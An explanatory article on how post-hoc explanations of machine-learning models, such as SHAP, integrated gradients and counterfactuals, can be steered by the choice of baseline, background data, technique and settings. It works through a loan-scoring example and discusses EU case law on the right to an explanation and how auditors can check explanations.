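# How explanations of AI models can be steered, and how to audit them as evidence

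## What an explanation of a model is, and when it serves as evidence

An explanation of a machine-learning model is an account of why the model produced a particular output, or of how its outputs generally depend on its inputs. Some models, such as a points table for loan applications, are simple enough that anyone can work out the explanation by reading the model itself. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees are too complex for that, so people usually turn to a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate procedure produces after the model is trained. The *explanation provider*, such as a bank or an AI laboratory, produces the explanation, and the *explanation recipient*, such as a loan applicant or an auditor, receives it.

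An explanation depends on the provider's choices as well as on the model. The provider picks a technique, sets it up and decides how to present the result, and different choices can leave a reader with different beliefs about the same model decision. To *steer* an explanation is to change what it appears to show through these choices, deliberately or not.

A small invented example makes this easier to follow. A bank scores loan applicants by the formula

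score = 2 × income − 3 × debt

with both amounts in tens of thousands of euros, and it approves anyone who scores 6 or more. An applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 2 scores 10 − 6 = 4, and the bank declines her.

### The main families of explanation

A *feature attribution* gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Usually the number is meaningful only relative to some point of comparison. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with a customer whose income is 6, whose debt is 1, and whose score is therefore 9. The applicant's score is 5 points lower; her smaller income accounts for 2 of those points and her larger debt for 3. SHAP, a popular attribution method, makes this sort of comparison against a set of reference inputs, the *background data*, and averages over the orders in which the features could enter the calculation. LIME instead makes many small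 random changes to the input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear formula to them. Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks, adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature along a path from a single reference input, the *baseline*, to the actual input. A heat map overlays attributions on an image or a text so that the pixels or words with large values stand out.

A *counterfactual explanation* is a change to the input that would have changed the decision. If the applicant's income had been 6, she would have scored 6 and the bank would have approved her.

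Two other families describe the model more broadly. A *surrogate* is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one and shown in its place, such as a short decision tree that reproduces most of a neural network's loan decisions. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average output as one feature varies and the others keep their values from a dataset. The plot of the loan score against income is a straight line that rises 2 points for every 10,000 euros.

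Researchers also try to work out what particular neurons, or groups of connected components, in a neural network contribute to an output. A language model can write out reasons for its own answer, but these fit the definition of a post-hoc explanation only loosely, because the same model produces both the answer and the reasons.

### What lies between the model and the printed explanation

Before the applicant opens her letter, somebody at the bank has settled at least these matters:

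- which model to use, where several predict repayment about equally well;
- which explanation technique to apply to it;
- the technique's settings, such as how far LIME's random changes reach, or how a search for counterfactuals measures the size of a change;
- the baseline or the background data;
- the random seed, where the technique involves sampling, and which run to report;
- the display and wording, including how many factors the letter mentions and in what order.

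All of this can be done with true statements. The bank can correctly tell the applicant that it would have approved her with 10,000 euros more income, with about 6,700 euros less debt, or with 5,000 euros more income and 3,400 euros less debt. Every other combination that raises the score to 6 gives another true explanation. A bank that would rather not discuss how heavily it weighs debt can choose to give only the explanation about income.

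A letter claiming that 5,000 euros more income would have been enough on its own would be false, because the score would have been 11 − 6 = 5 and the bank would still have declined. Such a letter lacks *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. An applicant who acts on it will be refused again. The selected letter is faithful, and acting on it will get her the loan, but she will never learn that a euro of debt lowers her score more than a euro of income raises it.

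An attribution such as "Your income lowered your score by 2 points" can be true when the applicant is compared with one reference customer and false when compared with another. If the letter leaves out the reference, the applicant can't tell whether the statement is true.

### When somebody relies on it

Most explanations are not used to prove anything. For example, an engineer looks at an attribution, gets an idea about a bug and tests it. An explanation becomes evidence when somebody relies on it to support a claim that another party could dispute, and how much it has to establish depends on the claim.

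An applicant who contests a bank's refusal wants to know what affected her own score. If she suspects that her postcode lowered it, a true statement about her income does not answer her question. A firm answering a regulator usually has to defend a broader claim, such as that its model does not disadvantage older applicants. Explanations of fifty decisions that the firm selected provide very little evidence about the other hundred thousand. A laboratory may support a safety claim with an account of a model's internal parts or with reasoning that the model wrote out. The claim concerns behaviour that nobody has observed yet, so the explanation has to hold for new inputs as well as old ones.

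In the European Union, the declined applicant now has a fairly firm legal footing. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union on 27 February 2025. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to disclose meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, but the firm pleaded trade secrecy. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her, including her score, showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court that had to enforce the disclosure noticed that this explanation described a creditworthy customer, even though the actual assessment had led to her refusal.

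The legal question, which had divided scholars for years, was whether Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) creates a right to an explanation. The article entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts one objection, that the GDPR's explicit mention of an explanation is in a recital, part of the preamble, and recitals are not binding.

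The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) confers a right to an explanation, which must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The main purpose of the explanation is to let the person express her view of the decision and contest it. A firm cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every computational step, since neither is concise and intelligible. For profiling like CK's, the judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation. A firm that claims trade secrecy must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The court therefore ruled against Austria's practice of denying access, as a matter of course, whenever it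 would compromise a business secret.

The words "actually applied" exclude a false explanation but do much less to exclude a selective one. The sentence about income and the sentence about debt both describe a variation that would have changed the result, and the judgment contains no rule for choosing between them. The judges also did not take up the checking procedure that the Vienna court's expert had proposed. The expert wanted the firm to disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The firm would also list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the account. The ruling requires a true explanation but gives her no comparable way to check whether she has received one.

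The GDPR right attaches to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can also cover decisions in which a human uses a system's output. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, a person may demand from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, and the system must be a high-risk one listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) finds some similarity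 between Article 86, the GDPR and the parallel right in the Consumer Credit Directive, and treats the GDPR as an important guide to what the directive requires, so the reasoning in CK's case may well apply beyond the GDPR.

The Act's amended timetable does not settle whether Article 86 already applies. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed much of the Act's regime for high-risk systems. The new timetable, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* reproduces, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date. That date covers Article 86, so on its face the right already applies. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, and the relevant sections of that chapter do not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. In recital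 40 of the Omnibus, on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law portal, legislators justify the delay by the late arrival of standards and national authorities. They mention only those sections of Chapter III, so the recital does not settle the question either. A bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk for the purposes of Article 86 before December 2027. An applicant could reply that Annex III already names credit assessment and that the legislators did not change the date for Article 86.

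### The argument from opposed interests

Three years before the ruling, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations cannot do what the law requires of them. Their argument concerns individual decisions by models that work on tables of personal data. They call a context *cooperative* if everyone involved wants the same thing, as when a team debugs its own model, and *adversarial* if the provider and the recipient of the explanation want different things. The standard adversarial case is a refused loan. The applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so the bank has a reason to supply one that she cannot challenge.

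Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation helps a recipient to contest a decision, or to do better next time, only if it is true.
2. A complicated model has no single true reason for an output. Each technique picks out a different property of the model, and no fact makes one of them the correct one to report.
3. The provider chooses the technique, its settings, the model and the reference data, and can defend many different choices as reasonable.
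4. A provider with opposed interests will choose what suits the provider.
5. An examiner can check an explanation against the model only if she can query the model, and then she can test its decisions directly and ignore the explanation.

They conclude that in adversarial contexts such explanations are at best pointless and at worst harmful, because a reader may wrongly believe that a decision was objective or justified.

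Bordt and colleagues back the claims about ambiguity with experiments. On Adult-Income, a dataset for predicting people's incomes, they applied four techniques to one model's prediction for one person. SHAP gave a large value to the first of the twelve features, while DiCE, a counterfactual method, ranked the ninth highest. On German Credit, a dataset with twenty features per applicant, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. For a typical applicant on whom two models agreed, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the first model also worked for the second. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that pools many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP explained a shared prediction differently for each model. In an artificial example with two population groups, switching the reference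 data from one group to the whole population moved the attribution almost entirely from one feature to another. On a breast cancer dataset, SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

These demonstrations use small public datasets, and several cover only a single data point. They show that a provider has room to choose, but not how much room a typical lender has or whether lenders use it.

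The argument rests mainly on the claim that there is no single true reason for a decision, which needs a qualification. Even if no one explanation of a decision is the right one, a given statement about the model is still true or false. For example, "You would have been approved with 5,000 euros more income" is false of the loan formula, and a single query can show this. So the ambiguity lets the provider choose among true explanations but does not justify false ones. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that an examiner can test explanations for internal consistency, but they give this point little attention.

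A true explanation can also be useful even if it was selected from several. The applicant who learns that 10,000 euros more income would have been enough can try to earn it, and if she does and the bank keeps its model, she will get the loan. The same explanation won't help her prove discrimination. The argument treats succeeding next time and contesting a decision together, but it is much stronger about contesting a decision.

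Complexity is only partly to blame, since even a linear formula with two variables has endlessly many true counterfactuals. Bordt and colleagues expect inherently interpretable models, which people can read directly, to escape much of their criticism, but they know of no research on such models in adversarial settings. If the loan formula is safer than a neural network, it is because the bank can print the whole formula, and the applicant can then work out any explanation the bank left out.

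The claim that explanations are redundant holds better for examiners than for applicants. Under the GDPR, a supervisory authority can obtain all the information it needs from a firm. With that access, it could run a bank's model on its own test cases and would have little reason to study explanations the bank chose. An applicant has only a letter and cannot query the model. CK's case suggests that some failures can be found without queries, because the explanation she received directly contradicted the decision. But a more careful firm would have sent her an explanation consistent with the decision.

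Other researchers have tried to repair post-hoc methods for legal use. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) derives mathematical guarantees for two example "explanation cards", one for counterfactual explanations of loan decisions and one for SHAP explanations in medical diagnosis. It argues that such cards could help firms meet the AI Act's transparency duties. Such guarantees concern what a recipient may infer from an explanation, but they would not by themselves remove the provider's reason to prefer one true explanation over another.

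The remaining premise is that the parties have opposed interests. Without that conflict, explanations are just as ambiguous, but nobody gains by hiding the ambiguity. A team debugging its own model can run several techniques and treat disagreement between them as a reason to look further. If an attribution points to postcode, the team can vary the postcode, or retrain without it, and see whether the decisions change. If the lead is wrong, the team loses an afternoon. Bordt and colleagues even count the abundance of counterfactuals as an advantage in this setting. But cooperation can't supply facts missing from the data. In their medical example, an explanation algorithm attributes a disease to age when the real cause is smoking, which nobody recorded, so the company and the doctor may both get the cause wrong even though both want the right answer.

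The context of an explanation can also change after it is made. If the bank's engineers make a chart to find a bug, the context becomes adversarial when the legal department sends that chart to an applicant. A laboratory's safety claim has a mixed context from the start, because its researchers want to know whether the model is safe and the company also wants to release it. A regulator who reads the researchers' account of the model's internal parts has reason to ask who chose the examples, even if the researchers were not trying to persuade anyone.

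## How the baseline or background data changes an attribution

When a bank explains a loan refusal with a feature attribution, the explanation depends on the baseline it compares the applicant to. For the same applicant and loan formula, one baseline makes her debt look like the problem, while another attributes the whole shortfall to her income and none of it to her debt.

### Where the reference enters the formulas

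SHAP takes its arithmetic from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a team's earnings among its members. Here the members are the input features and the earnings are the model's output. The attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, the sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the size of the group. The *value function* v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and all the others have reference values. The last bracket is therefore the change in output when feature i switches from its reference value to its actual value, with the group S already switched. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i, so the whole sum is an average over orderings.

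The baseline or background data affects an attribution only through v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are present. With a single baseline, the absent features take the baseline's values. With background data, *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) defines v(S) as the model's average output over many reference inputs, which supply the absent features' values. In both cases, the attributions add up to the model's actual output minus either its output for the baseline or its average output over the background data.

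Integrated gradients needs a model whose output changes smoothly with its input. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, write the attribution of feature i as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the model, x is the input and x′ is the baseline. As α rises from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, and ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to feature i at that point. The integral is the average slope along the line, and the formula multiplies it by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the feature's change from baseline to input.

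These attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called *completeness*. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, derive it from the standard calculus theorem that adding up the slopes along a path gives the difference in height between its ends. So the baseline determines how much each feature changes along the path, where the method measures the slopes, and the size of the total divided among the features.

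### The declined applicant against different references

The declined applicant, with an income of 5 and a debt of 2, scored 4 under the formula 2 × income − 3 × debt. Suppose that the average applicant has an income of 4 and a debt of 1. The Shapley value then needs four evaluations of the formula:

- income and debt both at the reference: 8 − 3 = 5;
- her income with the reference debt: 10 − 3 = 7;
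- her debt with the reference income: 8 − 6 = 2;
- her income and her debt: 10 − 6 = 4.

The two orderings each have a weight of ½. Her income adds 2 points whether it switches first (from 5 to 7) or second (from 2 to 4), so its attribution is +2. Her debt subtracts 3 points in either position, so its attribution is −3. On this account, her income helped her, and her debt is the reason her score fell overall, from 5 to 4.

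Now suppose the average approved applicant has an income of 7 and a debt of 2. The applicant also has a debt of 2, so her debt contributes nothing, and only her lower income reduces her score, by 4 points.

| Reference | Reference score | Income | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (income 4, debt 1) | 5 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Average approved applicant (income 7, debt 2) | 8 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
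| No income and no debt | 0 | +10 | −6 | +4 |

Integrated gradients gives the same numbers, because the slopes of this formula are 2 and −3 everywhere. For any linear formula, an attribution is the feature's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the reference average.

All three rows are correct. If an applicant wants to know why she scored below the typical applicant, the right comparison is the average applicant. If she wants to know why others got loans and she did not, it is the average approved applicant.

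The choice of reference can be easy to miss. Higgs and colleagues note that the meaning of an all-zero reference depends on how engineers prepared the data. If the engineers first subtracted the average from every feature, as many do, zero is the average applicant; otherwise, it is a person with no income and no debt. The same software setting can therefore produce the first row of the table or the last.

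### Features that match the baseline

Debt gets an attribution of zero in the second row because the baseline and the applicant have the same debt, 2. In integrated gradients, this makes the multiplier xᵢ − x′ᵢ zero. The model still uses debt, and another 10,000 euros of it would lower the applicant's score by 3 points.

When a model is nonlinear, a feature can get a nonzero attribution even if its value equals the average in the background data. For example, if a model's output is debt squared and the background data contains two customers with debts of 1 and 3, an applicant with a debt of 2 matches their average debt. Her output is 4, but the average of their outputs is 5, so her debt gets an attribution of −1.

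The same arithmetic affects dark pixels in images. Image formats usually store black as zero, and an all-black picture is a common baseline. A dark pixel then barely differs from the baseline, so integrated gradients gives it almost no attribution, even if the classifier recognised a beetle because it was black. A white baseline has the same effect on bright pixels. Higgs and colleagues regard zero as a natural reference for image classification, since near-zero pixels are often uninformative background. That is reasonable for an image of a white digit on a black background, but not for a photograph of a dark mole on pale skin.

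Sturmfels and colleagues analysed this sensitivity in 2020. They argued, as Martino and Tschiatschek summarise it, that each baseline encodes a different notion of a missing feature.

The baseline also affects attributions outside image models. Higgs and colleagues trained a small neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three linked equations whose chaotic solutions trace a butterfly shape with two lobes. Near the centre of the butterfly, tiny changes in the variables x and y decide which lobe the system enters next, and the network's output is most sensitive to them there. Input×Gradient multiplies each slope by the input's value, which gives it an implicit baseline of zero. It therefore gives x and y little attribution near the centre, where both are close to zero. Integrated gradients measured from the system's average state also shows little importance there. A reader could wrongly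 conclude from these low attributions that x and y hardly matter near the centre.

### Filling in features that depend on each other

Another choice is whether the values filled in for unknown features should be consistent with the known ones. Suppose v(S) requires the model's output when only a person's age, 35, is known. *Marginal* Shapley values fill in the other features independently of age, so the 35-year-old may be listed as retired. *Conditional* Shapley values fill them in with values that occur among 35-year-olds.

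A model with two features shows how much this can matter. Let f = x₁, so that the model never reads x₂, and let x₂ be an exact copy of x₁ in the data. For the person in question both features equal 1, and in the population both have a mean of 0. When neither feature is known, the average output is 0. When x₁ is known, with or without x₂, the output is 1. The two approaches differ only when x₂ alone is known:

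- Marginal filling draws x₁ from the whole population, so the average output is 0. Feature x₁ then adds 1 in either ordering and x₂ adds nothing, which gives the attributions (1, 0).
- Under conditional filling, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the output is 1. Whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, which gives (½, ½).

Researchers describe the dispute as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". The argument for marginal values is that changing x₂ never changes the output of f, so giving x₂ any credit misdescribes the model. The argument for conditional values is that marginal filling runs the model on impossible inputs, such as x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1, where its behaviour may be an accident of training. A practical weakness of conditional values is that somebody has to estimate which values go together, and Lee and colleagues point out that errors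 in the estimate pass directly into the attributions.

An auditor can use the two approaches to check different complaints. Suppose x₁ is postcode and x₂ is ethnic origin, in a town where one determines the other. The marginal result (1, 0) supports the bank's statement that its model does not read ethnic origin. The conditional result (½, ½) shows that the score still varies with ethnic origin, which is what matters in a complaint about indirect discrimination. A bank that reports only marginal values can therefore make a true statement without addressing that complaint.

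Conditional values can be manipulated in a different way. If the data holds k identical copies of a feature, any one of them is enough to determine the output, so each gets 1/k of the attribution. A provider could therefore shrink an embarrassing attribution by including more near-duplicates of the feature. Under marginal filling, the column that the model uses would keep its full value.

Lee and colleagues propose keeping the marginal approach but excluding the impossible combinations, using the rules of the database that the training data came from. In their example, a lender rejects a 35-year-old self-employed applicant. The table contains both her age and her "life stage", which age determines. Kernel SHAP, a standard way of computing SHAP values, ranks life stage as the top feature with a value of about 0.23, partly because it evaluates the classifier on a 35-year-old in the life stage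 "older". Their method, RelShap, allows only life stages that fit the age. Life stage then drops to exactly zero and age becomes the top feature. Both results use all background rows and all groups of features, so sampling error cannot explain the difference.

RelShap gives life stage zero because it is redundant once age is known, not because the classifier ignores it. Under marginal filling, a feature that never affects the output always gets zero, so the value of 0.23 means that the classifier responds to the life-stage column on at least some inputs. Lee and colleagues caution that the exact zero may not carry over to other cases.

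### How much the reference matters in experiments

Mamalakis and colleagues (2023, reviewed by Higgs and colleagues) trained a network to predict global mean temperature from a map of the year's temperatures, and explained its prediction for 2022 against three baselines. The attributions spread broadly over the tropics and subtropics when the baseline was a map of 0°C everywhere. They highlighted land and midlatitude oceans when it was the average for 1850–1880, and were small everywhere when it was the year 2025, which was only 0.3°C warmer than 2022. Integrated gradients and a SHAP-based method gave almost identical maps when they shared a baseline, so the baseline mattered far more here than the choice between the two methods.

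Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *OperatorSHAP*. One of their models predicts the flow of a fluid through a porous material from a map of its permeability. They attributed the prediction at one point to the cells of the map, first with a baseline of zero and then with each map's own mean. A cell with zero permeability blocks the fluid, so with the zero baseline the attributions were concentrated in the cells around the point, which control the flow into it. With the mean baseline, the fluid can pass everywhere, and the whole map contributed. The two sets of attributions had little in common, with a median correlation of −0.24 on a grid of 1,024 cells. For a second physical problem, diffusion with sorption, the median correlation was −0.02.

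The faithfulness score hardly reflected this. To compute it, Stiller and colleagues pick random groups of cells, add up each group's attributions and check how well the sum predicts the change in output when only those cells have their actual values. A perfect score is 1. Their explainer's median score differed by 0.035 to 0.079 between the two baselines, depending on the problem and the grid, and they conclude that the baseline has no meaningful influence on the score.

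That conclusion applies to the score, not the attributions. The test compares each map with values of v(S) computed using the map's own baseline, so it measures how well the map describes the model relative to that baseline. In the loan example, (+2, −3) and (−4, 0) would both score a perfect 1, because each reproduces every value of v computed with its own baseline. A high faithfulness score is therefore no reason to prefer one baseline over another.

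Benchmark results in *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) suggest that faithfulness tests may favour explanations whose baseline matches the test's own. The benchmark ranked eight configurations of explanation methods on three datasets, with lower ranks being better. Kernel SHAP had an average rank of 3.74 overall with sampled background data and 4.86 with a baseline of zero. On three faithfulness tests, the sampled version ranked between 2.00 and 2.13 and the zero version between 5.63 and 6.50. On variants of the same tests labelled "black", the order reversed, with the zero version at 3.75 to 4.00 and the sampled version at 5.38 to 6.63. The label suggests that these variants replace features with zeros, which would favour an explanation that also uses zero as its baseline.

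Gajewski and colleagues also show that a patient's attribution can change when the outcome formula changes only for other patients. They simulated three groups of patients with two measurements each. In one dataset, every patient's outcome was X₁ + 0.2X₂. In the other, one group's outcome was X₁ − 0.05X₁X₂ and the other two groups kept the original formula. For a patient at the centre of an unaffected group, SHAP gave X₂ a positive value in the first dataset and a negative value in the second. This happened both with trained networks and with models that applied the formulas directly, so training error was not the cause.

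Gajewski and colleagues call this a flaw in SHAP. That seems too strong if the question is how the patient compares with the whole population, because that comparison did change. But it is a fair warning about how people may misread the result. A doctor who saw a negative value for X₂ might expect a higher X₂ to lower this patient's outcome, when a small increase from the patient's current value would raise it.

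Changing the background data sometimes makes little difference to an attribution. Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, explained predictions for time series such as heart recordings and share prices. They took one test case from each of four datasets and varied only the background set, ten times. Their own method, which attributes outputs to groups of variables over stretches of time, produced very similar maps each time. Kernel SHAP was the most sensitive to the background set of the six methods they compared.

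The formulas predict roughly this result when the background sets resemble one another. Large samples from the same data have nearly the same averages, and in the loan formula, shifting the average debt by 0.1 changes the debt attribution by only 0.3. Repeated runs can still differ when the samples are small. Stiller and colleagues also note that the mean and zero baselines almost coincide for physical fields whose mean is close to zero. But one case per dataset is weak evidence, and it does not show that a reference from a different population would be harmless.

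Kim and Park also replaced their usual mean values with zeros or noise on data from an electricity transformer. A faithfulness score fell by only 4.0% with zeros and 4.8% with noise. Given the porous-material example, a stable score is weak evidence that the attributions themselves stayed the same.

### A background sample that hides a feature

If honestly drawn samples from one population give similar results, a provider who wants a different result needs a skewed sample. Laberge and colleagues have shown that such a sample can hide a feature's role. The provider manipulates only the choice of people in the background data, leaving the model unchanged and computing every value correctly.

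In the loan example, a small change in the background data can make the declined applicant's debt look like a minor factor. Her debt gets −3 when the baseline is the average applicant, who has a debt of 1. If the bank picks a background sample that includes more heavily indebted customers, so that the average debt is 1.8, her debt gets only −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. Her income still gets +2, because the average income is still 4.

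Completeness offers a partial check. The attributions now add up to +1.4, so anyone who knows the applicant's score of 4 can work out that the background sample has an average score of 2.6. An auditor who knows that the average over all applicants is 5 would notice the mismatch. But the bank can pass this check by also picking customers with higher incomes. With an average income of 5.2 and an average debt of 1.8, the background score is 5 again. Income gets −0.4 and debt −0.6, and the total is −1, as it was with the honest sample.

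So the auditor needs the sample itself, or at least its average for each feature. If the bank has to fix the sample before it sees any attributions, preferably by a random draw that the auditor can repeat, it can't try different samples until one gives a convenient answer. If the bank also discloses the sample, the auditor can compare it with the full population and recompute the attributions. Neither step determines which population is the right one, since even a random sample of approved customers would still give the applicant's debt an attribution of zero.

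### Averaging over baselines, or choosing one for the question

Some methods are meant to make an attribution depend less on any single baseline. Martino and Tschiatschek describe Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, usually drawn from the data. This largely solves the dark-pixel problem, because no colour matches every baseline. Other researchers give more weight to baselines they consider more suitable.

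Someone who averages attributions over several baselines still has to choose the population. The average of the loan attributions (+2, −3) and (−4, 0) is (−1, −1.5), which is the attribution the applicant would get when compared with an imaginary customer with an income of 5.5 and a debt of 1.5. This customer is halfway between the average applicant and the average approved applicant, and probably no one would want that comparison. Averaging works well when the baselines are interchangeable, such as random images from one collection, but when each baseline corresponds to a different question, averaging mixes the answers.

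FRInGe, Martino and Tschiatschek's own method, defines the reference by the model's output. It gradually changes an image until the classifier gives roughly equal probability to every class, and adds up the slopes along the way. On six image classifiers, its clearest gain was on one evaluation score, and it was competitive on the others. The method removes the need to choose a colour such as black or grey to represent "no information", but using equal probabilities to represent it is still a choice. For a two-way loan classifier, the reference would be an applicant with an even chance of approval. Martino and Tschiatschek accept that other targets may suit other problems, and the method adds settings of its own, such as the size of each step.

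Gajewski and colleagues' method, VARSHAP, does not use distant background data. It varies the features slightly around the actual input and measures how much less the output varies when a feature is held fixed. For a linear model, the size of a feature's attribution is its squared coefficient times the variance of those small changes. In the loan formula, that gives income 4 and debt 9 if both vary equally, and every applicant gets the same values, whether approved or declined. These values are useful for learning what the formula is sensitive to near a given applicant, but they cannot explain why she was refused and her neighbour was not.

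Both Higgs and colleagues and Stiller and colleagues recommend a simpler remedy, which is to choose a baseline that fits the purpose of the explanation and report it with the attributions. This is more convincing than averaging over references because it treats the reference as part of the question. It also rules out some references. The average applicant scores 5, below the threshold of 6, so the bank would have refused that person too. If the bank attributes its decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) instead of the score, the Shapley values against the average applicant are +½ for income and −½ for debt. They sum to zero because the two decisions are the same. Against the average approved applicant, they are −1 and 0. Integrated gradients fails under either reference because a yes-or-no output has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Stiller and colleagues found that the method returned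 only zeros on such outputs.

An applicant who wants to contest a refusal therefore has good reason to ask for a comparison with approved customers. The bank could still choose whether to use all approved customers, only those who barely passed, or only those with debts like hers, and the last group would again reduce her debt's attribution to zero. If the model is nonlinear, the bank might not even approve someone with the average profile of its approved customers.

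A baseline chosen to fit a question is only as good as the question, so a provider whose interests conflict with the applicant's should not choose the question alone. A regulator could prescribe the reference group, or the applicant could name it. The bank could also show her the first two rows of the table, so she could see that she scored below the average applicant because of her debt and below the average approved applicant because of her income.

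## How the technique, its settings and repeated runs change the result

Even if the bank and the applicant agree on a reference customer, the bank still decides how to compute the explanation. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes three ways a provider can exploit this without changing the model or the data, while keeping the explanation technically correct. The provider can switch to another technique, change the technique's settings or software, or run a technique with a random component several times and keep the result it prefers.

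Goethals and colleagues also suggest what a provider might gain. A bank could hide discrimination, or give a customer the counterfactual that leads to the interest rate most profitable for the bank. A recruiter could tell favoured candidates about small changes they can make, and tell older candidates only about things they can't change. These scenarios are hypothetical and don't show how often providers do this.

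### One refused applicant, many counterfactuals

Goethals and colleagues illustrate the first strategy with a refused applicant from the Australian Credit dataset, which records fourteen features per person. They report ten counterfactual algorithms and list nine, one of which (GeCo) found no counterfactual. The other eight proposed these changes:

| Algorithm | Number of features changed | Features |
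|---|---|---|
| SEDC | 1 | bank account |
| DiCE | 1 | other investments |
| CBR | 2 | bank account, residence time |
| NICE (sparse) | 4 | residence time, job status, employment time, savings |
| NICE (prox) | 5 | the same four and age |
| NICE (plaus) | 7 | age, residence time, home status, occupation, employment time, housing expense, savings |
| NICE (none) | 8 | the same seven and job status |
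| WIT | 14 | all of them, including sex |

Goethals and colleagues conclude that a provider can get any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms. For four of the fourteen features, including sex, this is true only because WIT changed every feature at once, which is useless as advice to an applicant. The other seven explanations together include the other ten features. SEDC and DiCE are the most useful pair for a provider because each gives an explanation with a single feature, and the two features differ. These results cover only one applicant, but Goethals and colleagues cite Brughmans and colleagues, who confirmed on several datasets and classifiers that a provider can often include or exclude a chosen feature.

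Four of the table's rows come from versions of one algorithm, NICE, so they also illustrate the second strategy, changing the settings. The loan example shows how this works. Raising the declined applicant's income from 5 to 6 gives her the 6 points she needs, and cutting her debt from 2 to 1 gives her 10 − 3 = 7. Each change is 10,000 euros and reverses the decision, so a program that searches in steps of 10,000 euros finds two equally small counterfactuals, and the bank can report either one.

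With finer steps, the result depends on how the program measures the size of a change. The smallest sufficient change is 10,000 euros in income (20% of her income) or about 6,700 euros in debt (33% of her debt). The program returns the debt explanation if it searches for the smallest change in euros, and the income explanation if it searches for the smallest percentage change. Either setting would look reasonable in a technical document.

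Some settings allow more blatant steering. DiCE, for example, accepts a list of the features it may change. Goethals and colleagues point out that if a provider leaves demographic features off that list, the counterfactuals will never reveal discrimination.

### Measuring disagreement between methods

Feature attributions raise the same difficulty, because different explanation methods give different accounts of the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this the *disagreement problem* in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees compared which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Almost none compared the attribution values themselves, because different methods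 use different scales.

Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Suppose one method's top four features are debt (−), income (+), age (+) and postcode (−), in that order, and another's are debt (−), income (−), job (+) and age (+). Four of the measures compare the two lists:

- *Feature agreement* is the share of features that appear in both lists, here 3 of 4.
- *Rank agreement* also requires the same position, which leaves debt and income, 2 of 4.
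- *Sign agreement* requires the same sign but not the same position, which leaves debt and age, 2 of 4.
- *Signed rank agreement* requires both, which leaves only debt, 1 of 4.

The other two measures cover a set of features that the user selects. *Pairwise rank agreement* is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order, and *rank correlation* compares the two orderings as a whole. For debt, income and age, both measures equal 1, because both methods rank the three in that order. The same two explanations therefore score from 0.25 to 1 depending on the measure, so a provider that reports that its methods agree should say which measure it used.

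Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods: Vanilla Gradient, which reports the slope of the output with respect to each feature; SmoothGrad, which averages those slopes over noisy copies of the input; integrated gradients; and Gradient × Input (also called Input×Gradient). The researchers used large samples for methods that involved sampling, so random error probably explains little of what they found.

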